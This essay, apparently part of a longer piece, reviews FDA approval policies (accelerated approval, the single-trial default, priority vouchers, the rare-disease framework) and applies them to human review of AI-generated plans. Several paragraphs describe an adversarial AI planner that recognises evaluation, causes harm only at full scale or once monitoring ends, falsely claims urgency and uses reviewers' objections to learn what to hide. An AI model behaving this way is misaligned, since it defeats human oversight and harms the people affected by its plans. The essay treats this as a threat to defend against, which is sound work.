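In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown that 20 of them (43%) helped patients live longer or better. The FDA had given full approval to 29, so at least nine had obtained it without such evidence. Ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

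Failed uses of cancer drugs now leave the market sooner. Liu and colleagues found that the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the decade they studied. But Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on sale for 12 years. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA did not finish withdrawing it until April 2023.

Whether this record is good depends on how much harm the other 26 uses did. If all 26 were useless and patients took them for as long as they had early access to the 20 good ones, the policy did more good than harm only if the harm from a useless drug was less than 0.77 times the benefit from a good one. Assuming that all 26 were useless is pessimistic, since some may work. But failed drugs may also stay on sale for longer than the period of early access to good ones. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*, Congress has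 since let the FDA require the larger trial to be under way before approval, and has sped up withdrawals.

People could first test an AI plan in a small, reversible trial. Suppose lenient reviewers approve 855 good plans and 20 bad ones, and people first carry out each plan at a tenth of its full scale. Each bad plan does harm of 15 during its trial, or 300 in total. If the trials expose 15 of the bad plans, the remaining five do another 675 afterwards. The net benefit is 7,575, slightly more than with the better test, though this ignores the delay and assumes that no good plan fails its trial.

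Trials are much less useful against an adversarial planner, which can write a plan that does harm only at full scale or after monitoring ends. A drug cannot change its effects because researchers are watching. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models could often tell when they were being evaluated. In the earlier example with disguised plans, lenient review approved 60 bad ones. If all 60 cause no harm during their trials, the net benefit is −450, compared with 1,800 for strict review without trials. A reviewer who becomes lenient because a trial will follow can do worse than a strict reviewer who runs no trials.

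A trial still helps if the planner cannot tell it from full use, or if the harm would have to appear at a small scale too. Keeping the plan permanently small and reversible can also limit the damage. Permission could expire unless a reviewer renews it, so that a doubtful plan doesn't continue just because the decision is slow, as Makena did.

### One trial instead of two

In February 2026, Prasad and Makary made one trial with supporting evidence the FDA's default. They argued that requiring two trials mainly protects against inert substances that succeed by luck, but that companies now choose drugs with a known biological mechanism and can check whether the drugs affect their target. They estimate that a single final trial costs $30 million to $150 million. Gibson Dunn estimates that a second trial costs $50 million to $500 million and adds two to four years.

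They also pointed out that a second trial does not correct a flaw both trials share, such as comparing the drug with an outdated treatment. Reviewers with only one trial to read could examine its design more closely. This is a good argument, but reviewers could do that and still ask for a second trial.

US law has allowed drug approval based on one trial since 1997, but companies used to have to explain why one was enough. Under the new default, the FDA has to explain why it needs a second. Prasad and Makary said the agency might still ask for two trials if a drug's mechanism was vague, if the trial measured only a short-term or indirect result, or if the trial had some other weakness.

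Dropping a trial lowers the threshold unless the supporting evidence is as good as that trial at detecting ineffective drugs. The trial in the earlier example passes 2.5% of ineffective drugs and 90% of effective ones. Suppose the supporting evidence favours 20% of the ineffective drugs that pass and 95% of the effective ones.

| | Two trials | One trial and supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective drugs approved, per 10,000 | 6 | 50 |
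| Effective drugs approved, per 10,000 | 8,100 | 8,550 |

In this example, the new rule approves more effective drugs and more ineffective ones. The supporting evidence would have to screen out 97.5% of the ineffective drugs that pass the first trial to keep wrongful approvals as low as two trials do. A plausible mechanism alone is unlikely to do that. Companies rarely begin a final trial without one, so most ineffective drugs that get that far have one too.

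The FDA's revised draft guidance of June 2026 recognises part of this problem. According to the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group, the draft allows approval based on one ordinary trial with strong supporting evidence, or one highly persuasive trial with early-phase evidence. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reports that the right significance level, under the draft, also depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial. If only one candidate in ten works, about 20% of the drugs that pass one trial at the usual 2.5% level do not work, compared with about 3% if half the candidates work. The draft says that 2.5% may be too lenient when few candidates work, and that a looser limit may be enough when confidence is already high.

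Much of the criticism concerned how the agency had made the decision. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked who had been consulted and what data supported the change. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the scientific considerations reasonable but wanted more detail. Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran the FDA's drug centre, gave the policy as one of his reasons for leaving. BioSpace's *It's Official* reports that he was undecided about it when the agency asked him to approve a press release that already quoted him.

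Prasad and Makary predicted a "surge" in drug development, but BioCentury's *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) described this as unlikely. Many drugs already won approval on one trial, so the possible benefit and harm of the change are both limited.

Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* describes a way the policy could hurt a good drug. Suppose each trial has a 4% chance of being spoiled, for example by medicine stored at the wrong temperature. A company that runs one trial then has a 4% chance of ending up with no usable results, compared with 0.16% for a company that runs two. But under the old rule a company usually needed both trials to succeed, and the chance that at least one would be spoiled was 7.8%. The new rule therefore makes serious setbacks less common, but each one leaves the company with no usable results.

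The policy has survived the departure of Prasad and Makary, the two FDA officials who wrote it. In June, *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (Turow, 2026) suggested that the agency might return to two trials. In July, the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that two other journal articles by Prasad and Makary were not FDA policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*). The draft guidance nevertheless keeps one trial as the default. The FDA labels it "not for implementation", and it was still a draft in early December, more than two months after the comment period closed. European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001 if the results are "exceptionally compelling", but in September their leaders argued against a "rigid, default position".

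A reviewer of AI plans could likewise replace a repeated test with a different kind of evidence. For a new delivery schedule, one realistic simulation and the company's records of similar changes would probably reveal more than two runs of the same simulation. If the planner is adversarial, the reviewer has to collect that evidence independently, because such a planner is good at producing persuasive explanations. A second test is also more useful against an adversarial planner if the planner does not know what the test will involve.

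### Priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA introduced priority vouchers and promised companies that received one a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. To qualify, a drug had to serve a national priority, such as responding to a health crisis, meeting a large unmet need or making medicines more affordable. The required standard of evidence stayed the same, but the company could submit its data in stages and talk to reviewers more often, and a panel of senior officials discussed the reviewers' recommendation.

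McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that the agency awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, including the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss. It approved several of them at least eight months early. If those drugs work as well as expected, patients benefited from them most of a year sooner.

It is harder to say how much of that gain came from the vouchers. In *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026), health policy professor Holly Fernandez Lynch said many of the drugs might have qualified for other kinds of fast review. One of the 12, the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, was approved about as quickly as other breakthrough cancer drugs usually are. Other applications may also have waited longer while reviewers worked on these drugs.

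Fernandez Lynch called the programme "the worst of both worlds", because it risked political influence for a limited benefit. Critics suspected that the agency favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, for instance on prices. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, warned that such short reviews could endanger patients. The research on review deadlines partly supports this concern, but the drugs have not been on sale long enough to test it.

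On 12 November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme. The agency has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner left in May, and the panel of senior officials is inactive. But the health department says that the pilot continues and that the FDA is studying comments from a public hearing in June. Nine drugs remain in the programme, and career scientists are again in charge of their timetables.

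A priority queue can reduce the harm from delay without changing any verdict. Suppose a reviewer has two plans that each take five days to review. One loses 10 units of benefit for each day it waits, and the other loses 1. Reviewing the urgent plan first loses 60 units, compared with 105 in the opposite order. An adversarial planner would call every harmful plan urgent, so the reviewer should set the order without relying on the planner's claims and give urgent plans the same checks as the rest.

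### Fitting the test to a rare disease

Ordinary trials often miss effective drugs for rare diseases because there are too few patients. Suppose a drug improves the average result by half a standard deviation, and the false-positive rate is limited to the usual 2.5%. A trial with 100 patients in each group has about a 94% chance of detecting the benefit, but a trial with 15 in each group has only a 28% chance.

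A regulator could loosen the limit from 2.5% to 10%, which would raise the chance of detection to about 53% but let through four times as many useless drugs. If doctors know how the disease progresses without treatment, the regulator could instead keep the limit at 2.5% and let researchers give all 30 patients the drug, then compare their results with that known course. This would raise the chance of detection to about 78%.

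The second approach works only if the old records accurately show how patients would have done without treatment. If untreated patients would have done a quarter of a standard deviation better than the records suggest, a useless drug would have a 28% chance of passing instead of 2.5%. The danger is smaller for diseases in which patients decline predictably, such as Sanfilippo syndrome.

On 14 October 2026 the FDA announced a framework meant to tailor its reviews to each rare disease. *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (Diamantas, FDA, 2026) reports that nearly 95% of patients with rare diseases have no approved treatment. Diamantas says the agency will consider patients' experience earlier and encourage its scientists to consult outside experts on each disease, while keeping its standards of safety and effectiveness. An analyst quoted in *FDA 'reset' continues with new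 plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) expects investors to face less of a "guessing game".

The framework is too new to have a track record. Its effect will depend largely on when the FDA accepts comparisons with past patients. Some commenters on an earlier FDA consultation about rare-disease trials asked the agency to reconsider its focus on randomised trials, according to RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence*.

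A reviewer judging a one-off AI plan, such as a hospital merger, could likewise compare it with the results of past mergers. An adversarial planner would suggest the most flattering comparison, so the reviewer should choose the past cases before reading the planner's argument. Even then, the comparison wouldn't help the reviewer catch a harmful step that no past merger contained.

### Asking for a revision

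A refusal is less harmful if the proposer can correct the problem and try again. FDA refusal letters often allow this, as with UX111, but earlier feedback could avoid much of the delay. The draft guidance on single trials recommends that companies discuss their evidence with the FDA before the final trials begin, when the design is still easy to change.

An AI planner can revise a plan in minutes. Suppose strict review refuses 270 good plans and 95 bad ones, and explains each refusal. If clearer explanations from the planner win approval for 180 of the good plans, and the second review again rejects 95% of the bad ones, people carry out 810 good plans and about ten bad ones. The net benefit rises from 5,550 to about 6,600, and would be higher if the planner also fixed some of the bad plans.

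An adversarial planner can use the same explanations to learn what to hide. In the example with disguised plans, strict review approves 30 bad plans and rejects 70. If the reviewer's objections help the planner get half of those 70 approved on the second attempt, the net benefit falls from 1,800 to −1,650, even though the same 180 good plans are rescued. A reviewer who suspects deception should limit the number of attempts, keep some tests secret, and check whether a revision removes the danger or only the sign that exposed it.
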